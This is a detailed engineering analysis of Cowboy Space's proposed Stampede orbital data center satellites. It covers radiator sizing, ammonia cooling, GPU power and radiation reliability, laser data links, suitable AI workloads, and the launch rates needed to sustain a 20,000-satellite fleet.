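The heat starts in the chip and passes through its metal lid into a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels for coolant. Pumps move the warmed coolant to the radiator and bring it back cooler. Heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, so the temperature drops at every step from the chip to the radiator.

The chips' temperature limit restricts how hot the radiator can run. Forethought notes that modern chips slow down at about 83 to 85°C and that the coolant is usually 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, so it puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) warns that a radiator at 77°C leaves little room for the temperature drops between it and the chip.

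Ammonia is a good coolant because it carries a lot of heat per kilogram and doesn't freeze until about minus 78°C. If it stayed liquid and warmed by 10 degrees as it passed through the computers, the pumps would have to move about 20 kilograms a second to carry a megawatt. With a pressure drop of two atmospheres and 50 percent efficiency, the pumps would use about 15 kilowatts.

Letting the ammonia boil in the cold plates would cut the flow to about 1 kilogram a second, because boiling absorbs so much heat. But bubbles don't rise in orbit, so the system would need another way to separate vapor from liquid. Turyshev also expects a boiling loop to be more complex and harder to protect against faults.

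### How much surface a megawatt needs

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

heat per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins, which count from absolute zero, and the result is in watts. Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, which scores 1. Good white paint scores about 0.9. At 60°C, or 333 kelvins:

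0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 630 watts per square meter

A megawatt would therefore need about 1,600 square meters of radiating surface. A cylinder 5 meters across would have to be about 100 meters long for that much outer surface, and the entire Big Iron rocket is 86 meters tall. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so 800 square meters of panel would be enough.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter of surface | Surface for 1 megawatt | Length of a 5-meter-wide cylinder | Area of a two-sided panel |
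|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 380 watts | 2,650 m² | 169 m | 1,330 m² |
| 40°C | 490 watts | 2,040 m² | 130 m | 1,020 m² |
| 60°C | 630 watts | 1,590 m² | 101 m | 800 m² |
| 80°C | 790 watts | 1,260 m² | 80 m | 630 m² |
| 100°C | 990 watts | 1,010 m² | 64 m | 510 m² |

These are minimum areas for a radiator that absorbs no heat from outside. Turyshev gets a similar 1,500 square meters at 77°C, because he assumes other parts of the satellite block some of the radiator's view of space. His base case for a megawatt of computing, which also allows for outside heat and the satellite's other equipment, needs 2,500 square meters.

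Smaller satellites are easier to cool. SpaceX's AI1, which Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes as a 150-kilowatt design, would need only about 240 square meters of surface at 60°C.

### Heat from the Sun and the Earth

A radiator in orbit also absorbs heat. Direct sunlight brings more heat per square meter than the radiator sheds from both faces at 60°C. White paint reflects most of the sunlight, but it absorbs the Earth's infrared radiation about as well as it emits its own.

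In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun, the Earth and the direction of travel are roughly at right angles to one another. A flat panel can be edge-on to two of them but has to face the third. At 60°C and an altitude of 700 kilometers, each choice has a different cost for a megawatt:

- Facing the Earth, the panel needs about 920 square meters.
- Facing the direction of travel, it needs about 860 square meters but plows through the thin air and adds drag.
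- Facing the Sun, it needs about 960 square meters with fresh white paint, and about 1,220 once radiation has darkened the paint enough to absorb a quarter of the sunlight.

Facing the panel toward the Earth looks best, since that avoids the drag and needs only 7 percent more area. But during the eclipse season, the Sun moves far enough to the side to shine on the panel at an angle.

Forethought slightly underestimates the heat a panel absorbs from outside. Its formula applies the paint's low absorption of sunlight to the Earth's infrared as well, whereas Turyshev's treats the two separately. Correcting this lowers Forethought's result for a two-sided panel at 20°C from 633 watts per square meter to about 585, which is too small a change to affect its conclusion that cooling is manageable.

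### Could the rocket's skin do the job?

According to Woodburn, the rocket's skin "becomes the data center's radiator." Cowboy Space has not published the upper stage's width or length, but the earlier estimates for Big Iron give a rough size. If the first stage is 4.5 meters wide, it would take up about 60 meters of the rocket's 86-meter length, leaving about 25 meters for the upper stage, including the computers.

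A cylinder of that size has about 350 square meters of side wall. At 60°C, the wall would shed 220 kilowatts, or about 200 after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Earth. That would cool one of the satellite's five racks. To shed the full megawatt, the wall would have to run at more than 210°C, far too hot for the chips. Even at 100°C, it would shed only about a third of a megawatt.

The metal has to be painted to radiate even that much heat. Bare stainless steel has an emissivity of about 0.2, so the same wall would shed only 50 kilowatts at 60°C. If its side faced the Sun, it would absorb about 60 kilowatts. The paint would also have to survive the climb through the atmosphere.

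Getting the ammonia to the skin would also be difficult. Ammonia stays liquid at 60°C only under about 26 times atmospheric pressure, far too much for the rocket's light propellant tanks, so it would have to flow through narrow tubes attached to the wall. Steel conducts heat poorly, so on a wall 4 millimeters thick the tubes would have to be about 10 centimeters apart to keep the metal between them warm. Covering the stage would take about 3.5 kilometers of tubing. Tubes on the oxygen tank would have to stay empty until the tank was drained, because liquid oxygen is cold enough to freeze ammonia.

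The tubes would weigh 0.5 to 1 ton if they were steel, with an inside diameter of 1 centimeter and walls 0.5 to 1 millimeter thick. A separate panel shedding the same 200 kilowatts would weigh about 0.4 to 0.7 tons with its plumbing, at the weights Forethought expects, or up to 1.8 tons at the top of Turyshev's range. Using the skin may therefore save a ton or more, or nothing. The skin's need for plumbing weakens Yaffe's argument about paying for the same metal twice.

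### What could close the gap

The calculation tests only the public description, so it doesn't prove that the design fails. The simplest explanation is that the skin is only part of the radiator, since Yaffe's June slides also show separate radiators. If the skin shed 200 kilowatts, Earth-facing panels at 60°C would need about 740 square meters to shed the other 800.

Two panels of that size, each 34 meters long and 11 meters wide, could extend from opposite sides of the stage and give the satellite its published width of 73 meters. The match may be a coincidence, but a satellite that wide would have room for enough radiator.

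Using less power would also help, but the slides describe the payload as one megawatt of computing "with associated power generation and cooling." By this description, the computers alone use the full megawatt, and the total heat is slightly higher. If a megawatt is instead a peak that the computers rarely reach, the radiators could be smaller, provided the operator slowed the chips whenever the coolant got too warm.

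Chips that tolerated more heat would help more. Raising the radiator's temperature from 60 to 100°C would reduce its area by more than a third, but the chips would have to run well above 100°C, and today's chips slow down at much lower temperatures.

A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could make the radiator hotter than the coolant. If it were half as efficient as physics allows, moving a megawatt of heat from 60 to 100°C would take about 240 kilowatts of electricity. The radiator would shrink by about a fifth, but the solar wings would grow by about a quarter. Forethought also concluded, in a first analysis, that heat pumps are more hassle than they are worth.

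Turning the waste heat back into electricity would require a larger radiator. SpaceWar estimates that real equipment would recover only 8 to 12 percent, and the engine would need a cold side at a lower temperature than the waste heat. If the cold side were at 20°C and the engine recovered 6 percent of the heat, the satellite would have to shed the other 94 percent at 20°C, which takes over 50 percent more radiator than shedding all of it at 60°C. Storing the heat is no better, since a megawatt would melt about 30 tons of wax on every orbit.

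The backs of the solar wings have far more area than the skin. A thin panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight that hits it, and radiates equally well from both faces, settles at about 58°C, even if all its electricity turns back into heat on the panel. The Earth's heat adds a few degrees. So a solar array large enough to power the computers is also about the size needed to cool them, if the heat can be spread across it.

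*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the backs of the solar panels, so that the heat has only a short way to travel. This layout would suit many small, separate computing jobs. Cowboy Space wants to keep its GPUs together in racks, so it would have to pump ammonia up to 60 meters along each wing and across the folding joints. Warming the wings would also make their solar cells less efficient.

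### Where the ammonia comes from

Woodburn does not say whether the ammonia is for the upper stage's main engine or its small thrusters, but the answer affects the cooling system.

If the main engine burned ammonia with liquid oxygen, the stage would start with about 60 tons of ammonia. The 1 percent left after the last burn would be 600 kilograms, probably enough to fill the cooling system. The coolant would then add almost no weight at launch, which fits the company's account of parts that do two jobs. However, an ammonia engine would reduce the payload.

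Ammonia could also be the propellant for small thrusters that heat it electrically, a sensible choice on a satellite with a megawatt of power. In 1999, the US Air Force flew an ammonia thruster that used about 26 kilowatts. But the thrusters would use up ammonia, so the satellite would have to reserve some for cooling. If the two systems shared a tank, one leak could disable the computers and leave the satellite unable to steer itself out of orbit. Separate tanks or isolation valves would reduce that risk.

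### What the cooling system would weigh

The International Space Station has the largest ammonia cooling system ever flown. Water collects heat inside the cabin and passes it to ammonia outside, because an ammonia leak indoors could poison the crew. A Stampede satellite would have no crew, so it could pump ammonia straight to the computers. The station's two main ammonia loops can shed about 70 kilowatts together, and a Stampede satellite would need about 14 times as much cooling.

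The station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought, so a megawatt's worth would weigh 77 tons. Much of that weight is due to their low temperature. The ammonia leaves the radiators at about minus 40°C, and a surface at 60°C sheds four times as much heat as one that cold.

Several radiator designs are meant to be far lighter. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says its aluminum radiator weighs a tenth as much per watt as the station's, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Data Centers Are Drinking Your Water*. Starcloud has tested it in a vacuum chamber and plans to fly it on its second satellite. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a water-cooled panel of graphite and aluminum that measures 2 by 3 meters, weighs 5 kilograms and sheds about 2 kilowatts of heat.

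| Radiator | Weight for 1 megawatt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Space station | 77 tons | In use in orbit (Forethought) |
| Turyshev's base case | 5 to 25 tons | Calculation |
| Starcloud | About 8 tons | Company claim after a vacuum test (Santa Cruz Works) |
| Forethought, carbon fiber at 20°C | 5.7 tons | Calculation |
| Forethought, carbon fiber at 40°C | 2.8 tons | Calculation |
| Tether-based design | 2.5 tons | Preliminary design |

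The earlier estimates for the racks and solar wings leave only 3 of Big Iron's 15 tons for the radiators, batteries, lasers and everything else. Only the two lightest radiators in the table would fit, and either would use up nearly all of those 3 tons. With the skin radiating a fifth of the heat, the panels could be smaller, though the skin's tubing would add back some of the mass saved.

Skeptics have a stronger case about the radiators' weight than about whether cooling is physically possible. Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* reports that researchers question whether large data centers can be cooled in space at all, while Forethought concludes that cooling is unlikely to be a major bottleneck. Forethought's panel at 40°C would have about 2,300 square meters of radiating surface, counting both faces, which is close to Turyshev's 2,500. They differ mainly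 on weight. Forethought allows 2.4 to 3.6 kilograms per square meter of panel, including plumbing, while Turyshev allows 2 to 10, including the structure and protection against punctures.

Turyshev estimates that the solar array, batteries and radiators together would weigh about 29 tons per megawatt, and that the rest of the spacecraft would bring the total to between 34 and 59 tons. To meet the 20 to 25 tons that Data Center Frontier reported, Cowboy Space would need a considerably lighter design than his base case, using hardware that nobody has flown at this scale.

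### Punctures, leaks and failed pumps

The radiator is a large target for dust and debris in orbit. In December 2022, a Soyuz capsule docked at the space station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide. The Russian space agency blamed a micrometeoroid, a grain of natural dust moving at many kilometers per second. Fragments of old satellites can do the same damage.

Turyshev gives a formula for the chance of getting through a mission without a puncture:

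chance of no puncture = e^(−punctures per square meter per year × area × years)

New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the application gives an estimated working life of five years. For 1,600 square meters of radiator to have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long without a hole, each square meter could be punctured only once in about 76,000 years on average. If only hits on the tubes mattered, and the tubes covered a tenth of the surface, the limit would be one hit per square meter in about 7,600 years.

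Turyshev's solution is to divide the radiator into sections that valves can isolate. If it had 50 sections, a hole would reduce the cooling by 2 percent, and a radiator built 10 percent larger than needed could lose several sections before the operator had to slow the computers. The valves, sensors and extra pipes would add weight, which is one reason his estimates are higher than Forethought's.

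Cowboy Space told the FCC that each satellite would have at most a 1 percent chance of a collision with a small object that causes loss of control and prevents disposal. A satellite could meet that standard and still lose its cooling, because a puncture might stop the computing without disabling the thrusters. The company also promised to carry no liquids that persist as droplets. Ammonia would meet that condition because it soon evaporates in sunlight. Droplets of liquid metal coolant that leaked from Soviet nuclear-powered satellites stayed in orbit for decades.

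Pumps can also fail. In 2010, a broken ammonia pump shut down one of the space station's two main cooling loops, and astronauts made three spacewalks to replace it. A Stampede satellite would have to rely on the spare pumps it was launched with.

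## The processors on board and their links to the ground

The published description of a Stampede satellite's computers changed between May and October 2026, although the power stayed at one megawatt. In May, SatNews reported just under 800 GPUs per satellite, using Nvidia's new Space-1 Vera Rubin module. The June slides described the payload as "hardware agnostic," which would allow other makers' chips. In October, Woodburn's coverage of the unveiling described the payload as five Vera Rubin racks.

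### How many GPUs a megawatt can run

Dividing the megawatt by the number of GPUs gives a quick check of the power available per GPU. That power also has to cover each GPU's share of the rack's other processors, memory and switches.

| Description | GPUs | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| May: Space-1 modules (SatNews) | Just under 800 | About 1.3 kilowatts |
| June: company slides (Yaffe) | 792 | 1.26 kilowatts |
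| October: five racks of 72 (Woodburn) | 360 | 2.8 kilowatts |

Each Vera Rubin rack uses roughly 200 kilowatts at full power, so one megawatt is about enough for five. But 792 GPUs would need eleven racks, which would use about 2.2 megawatts.

A change in how Nvidia counts its chips could explain most of the gap. Each Rubin GPU has two large pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia first counted the pieces and called the rack NVL144, then renamed it NVL72. Under the old count, five racks hold 720 GPUs, 72 short of the 792 that five and a half racks would hold. If the slides used the old count, the number of processors on the satellite has fallen by about a tenth since June. However, Nvidia had dropped that count by early 2026, months before Yaffe presented the slides.

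Cowboy Space may instead have planned to run 792 complete GPUs slowly. Chips do more work per watt at lower speeds because they can run at a lower voltage. But eleven racks as heavy as Nvidia's previous generation would weigh 15.4 tons, about all that Big Iron is supposed to lift. The old count is the more likely explanation, and 360 is the safer number for estimating what a satellite could do.

Nvidia's space hardware has changed too. Nvidia announced Space-1 in March without a release date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module*. An older Nvidia product page, *Space Computing*, presents the module as its hardware for orbital data centers. The current page instead features Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia and SpaceX announced on 1 December as a compact version of the NVL72 for use in orbit.

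Kyber Galaxy could save Cowboy Space a lot of weight. It holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors and weighs about half a ton, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*. Five would weigh about 2.5 tons, compared with the 7 tons assumed earlier for five ground racks. Saving about 4.5 tons would more than double the weight left for radiators, batteries, lasers and other equipment.

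That saving isn't certain, because a third of the ground rack's weight and volume is still a target, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Cowboy Space described its five racks five weeks before the announcement, so it is unclear which version it had in mind. Udinmwen reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026) that SpaceX helped design Kyber Galaxy and plans to launch it in 2027. Cowboy Space may therefore have to buy its computers from a product line that its largest competitor helped design.

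### What radiation does to a chip

A chip stores each bit, a one or a zero, as a tiny electrical state. Mouser's *engineering electronics that survive orbit* describes how a single fast particle can pass through a spacecraft's shielding and leave charge on a transistor, which may flip the bit. A flipped bit likely caused a JetBlue airliner to dive suddenly in October 2025, injuring 15 passengers.

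The effect depends on where the particle hits. Changing one of the billions of numbers in an AI model may not affect the answer, but changing an instruction or a memory address may crash the program. A particle can also cause latch-up, a fault in which current flows straight through the chip and can burn it out unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power.

Other damage builds up over years. Radiation traps charge in a chip's insulating layers, so its transistors leak current and switch less reliably until some stop working. Engineers measure this exposure in rads, a unit of absorbed energy.

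Satellites at 700 to 1,000 kilometers face more radiation than those at 500 because they fly closer to the inner Van Allen belt, where Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. The belt comes closest to the ground over the South Atlantic, where the field is weakest. At lower altitudes, thin air removes many of the protons. A satellite in a near-polar orbit encounters roughly two to three times as many penetrating protons at 700 kilometers as at 550, and about ten times as many at 1,000. Near the poles, the magnetic field also protects satellites less from solar storm particles.

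### Shielding and error correction

One centimeter of aluminum stops protons with energies up to about 50 million electron volts. Surrounding five full-size racks with that much aluminum would take about 1.3 tons, or 0.6 tons if the racks were a third of the volume. Stopping protons with twice the energy would take nearly four times the thickness, or more than 2 tons even for the smaller racks. Many protons in the belt have even more energy than that. Shielding is therefore effective at reducing long-term damage but can't prevent every bit error. The stage's tanks and structure would provide some protection without adding weight.

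Error correction deals with most of the rest. In a common scheme, memory stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5 percent. The check bits identify any single wrong bit, so the hardware can flip it back. If two bits in the same group are wrong, the hardware can detect the error but not correct it, so the computer has to reload the data or restart the job.

Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU per year at 500 to 600 kilometers. A satellite with 360 GPUs would have about 4 to 36 a year. If the rate rose tenfold at 1,000 kilometers, the worst case would be about one a day, which is tolerable if each error interrupts one rack for a few minutes. Errors that the hardware doesn't detect are more worrying, because a customer could receive a wrong result without warning.

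### What the tests have measured

The most relevant ground test comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. Its researchers ran AI work on a Trillium, one of the AI processors in Google's data centers, while exposing it to a beam of 67-million-electron-volt protons. The chip had no permanent faults up to 15,000 rads, which Forethought estimates is about 20 times the dose a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 kilometers. That makes the expected dose about 750 rads. The memory stacked beside the processor was more sensitive and began to behave irregularly at about 2,000 rads.

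Google's safety margin would be much smaller in Stampede's orbits. With the same shielding and 2.5 times the protons, a chip at 700 kilometers would collect about 1,900 rads in five years, close to the dose at which the memory became irregular. At 1,000 kilometers it would collect about 7,500 rads, half of what the processor survived but nearly four times the memory's threshold. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs also rely on stacked memory, though theirs could tolerate more or less radiation. On this evidence, the lower end of Cowboy Space's altitude range looks much safer for the computers.

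A proton beam is also a weak test of how a chip withstands rare, heavy particles such as iron nuclei, which leave far more charge and are more likely to cause latch-up. SpaceWar reports that EdgeCortix, which makes small AI chips, tested its Sakura II with heavy ions at Texas A&M University under NASA sponsorship and saw no destructive events. This is encouraging for AI chips in general, but a Rubin GPU is far larger and draws far more power.

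Cowboy Space has also tested computing hardware with high-energy particles. The June slides include a photograph of a test, but the company hasn't published doses or error rates. Yaffe said the company was working with chip partners on further protection.

Starcloud went further and flew a data-center GPU. Its 60-kilogram Starcloud-1 satellite carried one Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025, where the company used it to run an existing language model and train a very small one. This showed that such a chip can survive launch and do useful work in space. But the satellite flew below 400 kilometers, where radiation is much milder. One GPU is also too few to measure reliability. Even if it ran for a full year without failing, the true annual failure rate could be 50 percent, because at that rate any one chip would still have an even chance of lasting the year.

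### How long a satellite would stay useful

On the ground, technicians replace GPUs that fail. Replacing one in orbit at 700 kilometers would take a separate launch and a robot able to open a rack and disconnect coolant lines. No company offers that service, so Cowboy Space has to assume that no failed GPU will be replaced.

Forethought takes its failure rate from a cluster of 16,384 H100s at Meta, which had 419 failures in 54 days. Counting all of them would give a rate of 17 percent a year. Forethought uses 9 percent, which corresponds to about 220 failures, roughly the number that involved the GPUs and their memory. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure could be lower. It could also be higher in orbit, because Meta's chips weren't exposed to extra radiation or a rocket launch.

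If the failure rate stays constant:

share still working = (1 − yearly failure rate)^years

| Yearly failure rate | Working GPUs out of 360 after five years | Average share working over five years | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 309 | 93 percent | 23 years |
| 9 percent | 225 | 80 percent | 7 years |
| 20 percent | 118 | 60 percent | 3 years |

If 9 percent of the remaining GPUs fail each year, a satellite loses 38 percent of its GPUs in five years. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. That seems too much if the aim is to deliver a certain amount of computing over the five years, because the chips that fail do some work first. On average, 80 percent of the GPUs would be working, so 25 percent more satellites would be enough.

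How long a rack stays useful also depends on how many GPUs a job needs. At the 9 percent rate, a customer who needs 64 GPUs in one rack could use a 72-GPU rack for only about 15 months before the expected number of working GPUs fell below 64. Customers who need eight at a time could use the same rack for years. A failed switch or a coolant leak could also disable several good GPUs at once.

Cowboy Space could launch spare GPUs. It would need 577 at the start, or about eight racks, to have 360 left after five years. Eight ground racks would weigh more than 11 tons, while eight Kyber Galaxies would weigh about 4 tons. The spares would add little to the solar array or the radiators if they stayed off until needed.

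Newer chips would probably reduce the satellite's income more than failures would. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a satellite with no failures would earn 48 percent of what it would have earned over five years at a constant price. A 9 percent annual failure rate lowers this to 40 percent. Running the satellite for another five years would then increase its total income by only 11 percent. The five-year working life in the company's application is therefore sensible, even if many of the processors could last longer.

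### Sending data by laser

Cowboy Space plans to use lasers for customers' data and for controlling the satellites, with radio only as a backup for control. The transmitter varies the light billions of times a second to represent bits, and a telescope at the other end collects it. In space, nothing blocks the beam. Today's commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, according to Forethought.

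Lasers can also send data to the ground at high speed. In 2023 a small NASA satellite transmitted at 200 gigabits per second and delivered 4.8 terabytes in a single pass. Reaching a ground station every day is harder because clouds block the light. If each of five stations had clear skies 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be cloudy at once about 1 percent of the time. Stations have to be hundreds of kilometers apart because nearby ones share weather, and the satellites have to be able to route data to whichever station is clear.

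The dawn-dusk orbit complicates links to the ground, because a station at a middle latitude passes under it only around dawn and dusk. At an altitude of 700 kilometers, a single satellite would rise more than 30 degrees above the horizon at such a station less than twice a day on average, for a daily total of about six and a half minutes. At 100 gigabits per second, it could send down almost 5 terabytes in that time. A station near one of the poles would see the satellite on most of its 14 or 15 daily orbits.

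Eight satellites evenly spaced around one orbit at 700 kilometers would each have a line of sight to the next above the atmosphere. They could pass data around the ring, which would then need only one clear ground station somewhere beneath it. Until Cowboy Space has eight satellites, it could relay data through another company's network if the two used compatible equipment.

Delay is a minor problem. Light takes 2 to 3 milliseconds to reach the ground from a satellite directly overhead and about 74 milliseconds to travel halfway around the ring. Even a round trip over the longest route would add only about 0.15 seconds, while a long answer from an AI model can take many seconds to produce.

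### Which jobs suit an isolated megawatt

Inference, which means using a trained AI model to answer questions, suits orbital data centers well. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. It would fit in the memory of four Rubin GPUs, so each rack could run many copies without needing another satellite. Data Center Frontier notes that an operator can often retry a failed request.

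The answers also take up little space. If each of the 360 GPUs produced 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, every second, the text would amount to about 115 megabits per second, or 1.2 terabytes a day. In good weather, a satellite could send all of that down during its daily passes over one station. This supports Cowboy Space's argument that it could earn money from its first satellite, but only for batch jobs, such as summarizing a large archive overnight, because live chat would require continuous contact.

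Processing data from other satellites looks attractive because it can reduce a large set of images to a short report before anything is sent to the ground. According to Nvidia's older page, this cuts the delay from hours to minutes. But the satellite that takes the images needs a laser that can reach the data center, and its own small processor may be enough. Nvidia's Jetson, for example, runs on tens of watts. The best customers would have more data than a small processor could handle and would need results quickly, for example to track a wildfire or a missile.

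Satellites are poorly suited to training one large model together. The GPUs work on different examples and then have to combine their corrections to the model, usually after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that means exchanging at least 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the calculation took ten seconds, the GPUs would spend 94 percent of their time waiting. Each GPU inside a Vera Rubin rack has a connection almost 300 times as fast as that link.

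Faster links would narrow the gap. Data Center Frontier reports that Google has reached 1.6 terabits per second in the laboratory with one pair of transceivers. That speed would cut the exchange to ten seconds. Suncatcher's satellites would fly a kilometer or less apart to make such speeds possible in orbit, but Cowboy Space has announced no plan for tight formations.

Researchers have also trained smaller models by letting separate groups of GPUs run independently for hundreds of steps before combining their results. Exchanging results every 500 steps would waste only about 3 percent of the time, even over the 100-gigabit link. If this method works for the largest models, the case against training in orbit becomes much weaker. A single satellite could train a small model or adapt an existing one without this method, since all its GPUs are in the same place.

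### What Reason-2 can test

Reason-2 will be Cowboy Space's first chance to collect its own evidence in orbit. The June slides scheduled the company's second mission, which appears to be the same satellite, for the first half of 2027. Running the GPUs in bursts suits a small satellite because its structure can absorb each burst's heat and release it slowly. For example, a one-kilowatt GPU running for ten minutes would warm 20 kilograms of aluminum by about 33 degrees Celsius.

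The project with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration aims to improve how satellites transmit weather information, according to EcoPortal's *La NOAA y Cowboy Space Corporation prueban tecnología satelital* (2026). Weather data suits processing in orbit because forecasts lose value quickly with age. A live feed from a weather satellite would test the whole service, including the links, while old data loaded onto Reason-2 before launch would mainly test the computing.

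Reason-2 should produce good data on bit errors and crashes because they happen often enough to count. It could also show whether the software recovers without help and whether customers get correct results. If it flies at around 500 kilometers, as many small satellites do, engineers will have to adjust its error rates upward to estimate those in Stampede's higher orbits.

Permanent failures will be much harder to measure. If Reason-2 carried eight GPUs for a year and the true failure rate were 9 percent, there would be a 47 percent chance that none failed. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 10 percent, Cowboy Space would need about 29 GPUs to run for a year without a failure.

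The mission will also leave most of the megawatt design untested. Short bursts on a small satellite can't show whether ammonia pumps and large radiators can cool full racks around the clock, or whether 60-meter wings will open. If Reason-2 flies on schedule, the company will have about a year and a half to use its radiation data before Big Iron's planned first launch. That is probably enough time to add shielding or change the software, but switching processors that late could mean redesigning the racks, power supply and cooling.

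## How many launches 20,000 satellites would take

Each Big Iron launch would put one Stampede satellite in orbit, because the satellite is the rocket's upper stage. Nexithon Technologies notes that 20,000 satellites would therefore take 20,000 launches, plus replacements. The replacements matter more in the long run, because the oldest satellites would start to wear out while the company was still launching new ones.

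Once launches and retirements balance, the size of the fleet follows from a simple formula:

satellites in orbit = launches per year × useful life in years

The company's application gives the satellites a five-year life, so a fifth of the fleet would retire every year. Keeping 20,000 satellites in service would take 4,000 launches a year, or about 11 a day. One launch a day would sustain about 1,800 satellites.

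| Useful life | Launches a year for 20,000 satellites | Launches a day | Fleet that one launch a day sustains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4,000 | 11.0 | About 1,800 |
| 8 years | 2,500 | 6.8 | About 2,900 |
| 10 years | 2,000 | 5.5 | About 3,700 |

Cowboy Space could halve the number of launches by running each satellite for ten years, but the processors would be so outdated by then that they would earn little. The table's figures also depend on every launch succeeding. If the company lost one satellite in 20 at launch or soon after, it would need about 4,200 launches a year instead of 4,000.

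A slower launch rate would limit the size of the fleet as well as delay it. At 1,000 launches a year, Cowboy Space would have launched 20,000 satellites after 20 years, but no more than 5,000 would ever be working at once.

Other constellations need far fewer launches because each rocket carries many satellites. On 12 October 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 27 Starlink satellites from California, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026). SpaceX could maintain 10,000 Starlink satellites with about 74 launches a year if each launch carried 27 satellites and each satellite lasted five years.

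Larger rockets could do the same for data centers. In *SCRUBBED*, a study of American launch capacity, Colvin, Kim and Rao (2026) modeled a future in which US companies launch all the data-center satellites they have proposed. Rockets that lift 100 tons would have to fly about 6,800 times a year, or about 2,000 times if the satellites in large constellations weigh only 30 percent of what the companies have reported. Those estimates cover more than a million satellites, which the model groups on large rockets to reduce the number of flights. If one such rocket could take three 20-ton satellites to Stampede's orbits, Cowboy Space would need about 1,300 launches a year instead of 4,000.

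### Falcon 9 took 15 years to reach 165 launches a year

Rocket operators worldwide attempted about 320 orbital launches in 2025, and Falcon 9 made 165 of them. Stampede would need 12 times as many launches a year as the world total and 24 times as many as Falcon 9. It would need 44 launches every four days, compared with the three Falcon 9 launches in four days that Spaceflight Now reported during a busy stretch of October 2026.

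The table shows how Falcon 9's launch rate grew. The last column shows how many satellites would have been in orbit at the end of each year if each launch had added one satellite with a five-year life.

| Year | Years after first launch | Falcon 9 launches | Satellites in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2015 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 2018 | 8 | 20 | 59 |
| 2021 | 11 | 31 | About 105 |
| 2023 | 13 | 91 | About 220 |
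| 2025 | 15 | 165 | About 480 |

Even if every orbital rocket in the world had left one satellite in orbit, the fleet would have had only about 1,100 satellites at the end of 2025.

From 2021 to 2025, Falcon 9's launch rate grew by about 52 percent a year. If Big Iron flew twice in 2029 and then grew at that pace, it would reach 4,000 launches a year in 2047. If its launch rate doubled every year instead, it would get there in 2040. Either date helps explain why Cowboy Space has asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines.

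Big Iron would also have to be much more reliable than any rocket today. Through 2025, Falcon 9 lost its main payload in flight twice in about 580 launches. At the same failure rate, 4,000 launches a year would mean about 14 failures. After its second failure, in July 2024, Falcon 9 flew again in 15 days, which is unusually fast. Fourteen interruptions of that length would ground Big Iron for seven months of the year. To lose only one month, the company would have to cut failures to about one in 2,000 launches.

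### Several launches a day from each Trailhead

Cowboy Space wants to launch several times a day from sites it calls Trailheads, each with about four pads, according to Nexithon Technologies. The locations are unclear. An illustration with Wall's article shows the rocket leaving a desert, but in the company's animation the first stage lands on a platform at sea, according to an Uzbek news report (Matnazarov 2026, *AQŞ kosmosda ulkan hisoblaş tarmoğini yaratmoqçi*).

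The number of sites determines how quickly crews have to prepare each pad for its next rocket.

| Trailheads | Pads | Time between launches from one pad, at 4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.8 hours |
| 3 | 12 | 26 hours |
| 6 | 24 | 2.2 days |
| 10 | 40 | 3.7 days |
| 19 | 76 | 6.9 days |

Falcon 9 flew from three pads in 2025, and each pad averaged one launch every 6.6 days. At that pace, Cowboy Space would need 73 pads, or 19 Trailheads. SpaceX's fastest pad turnarounds have taken about two days. If every Big Iron pad could match that all year, six Trailheads would be enough.

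A dawn-dusk orbit makes a single busy launch site impractical, because rockets have to lift off when the site passes beneath the orbit, at roughly 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. A rocket launched an hour late would end up in an orbit turned about 15 degrees from the intended one. Each pad could therefore launch at most about twice a day, and four pads about eight times. If all the rockets flew south, satellites launched in the morning and evening would circle the Earth in opposite directions, so the company would have to keep them at different altitudes to avoid head-on collisions.

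Launching four rockets close together would make work difficult for the crews, who have to leave the area around a rocket while it is loaded with propellant. These evacuations can stop work on neighboring pads. Colvin and colleagues suggest that better analysis of how methane and oxygen explode could justify smaller evacuation zones.

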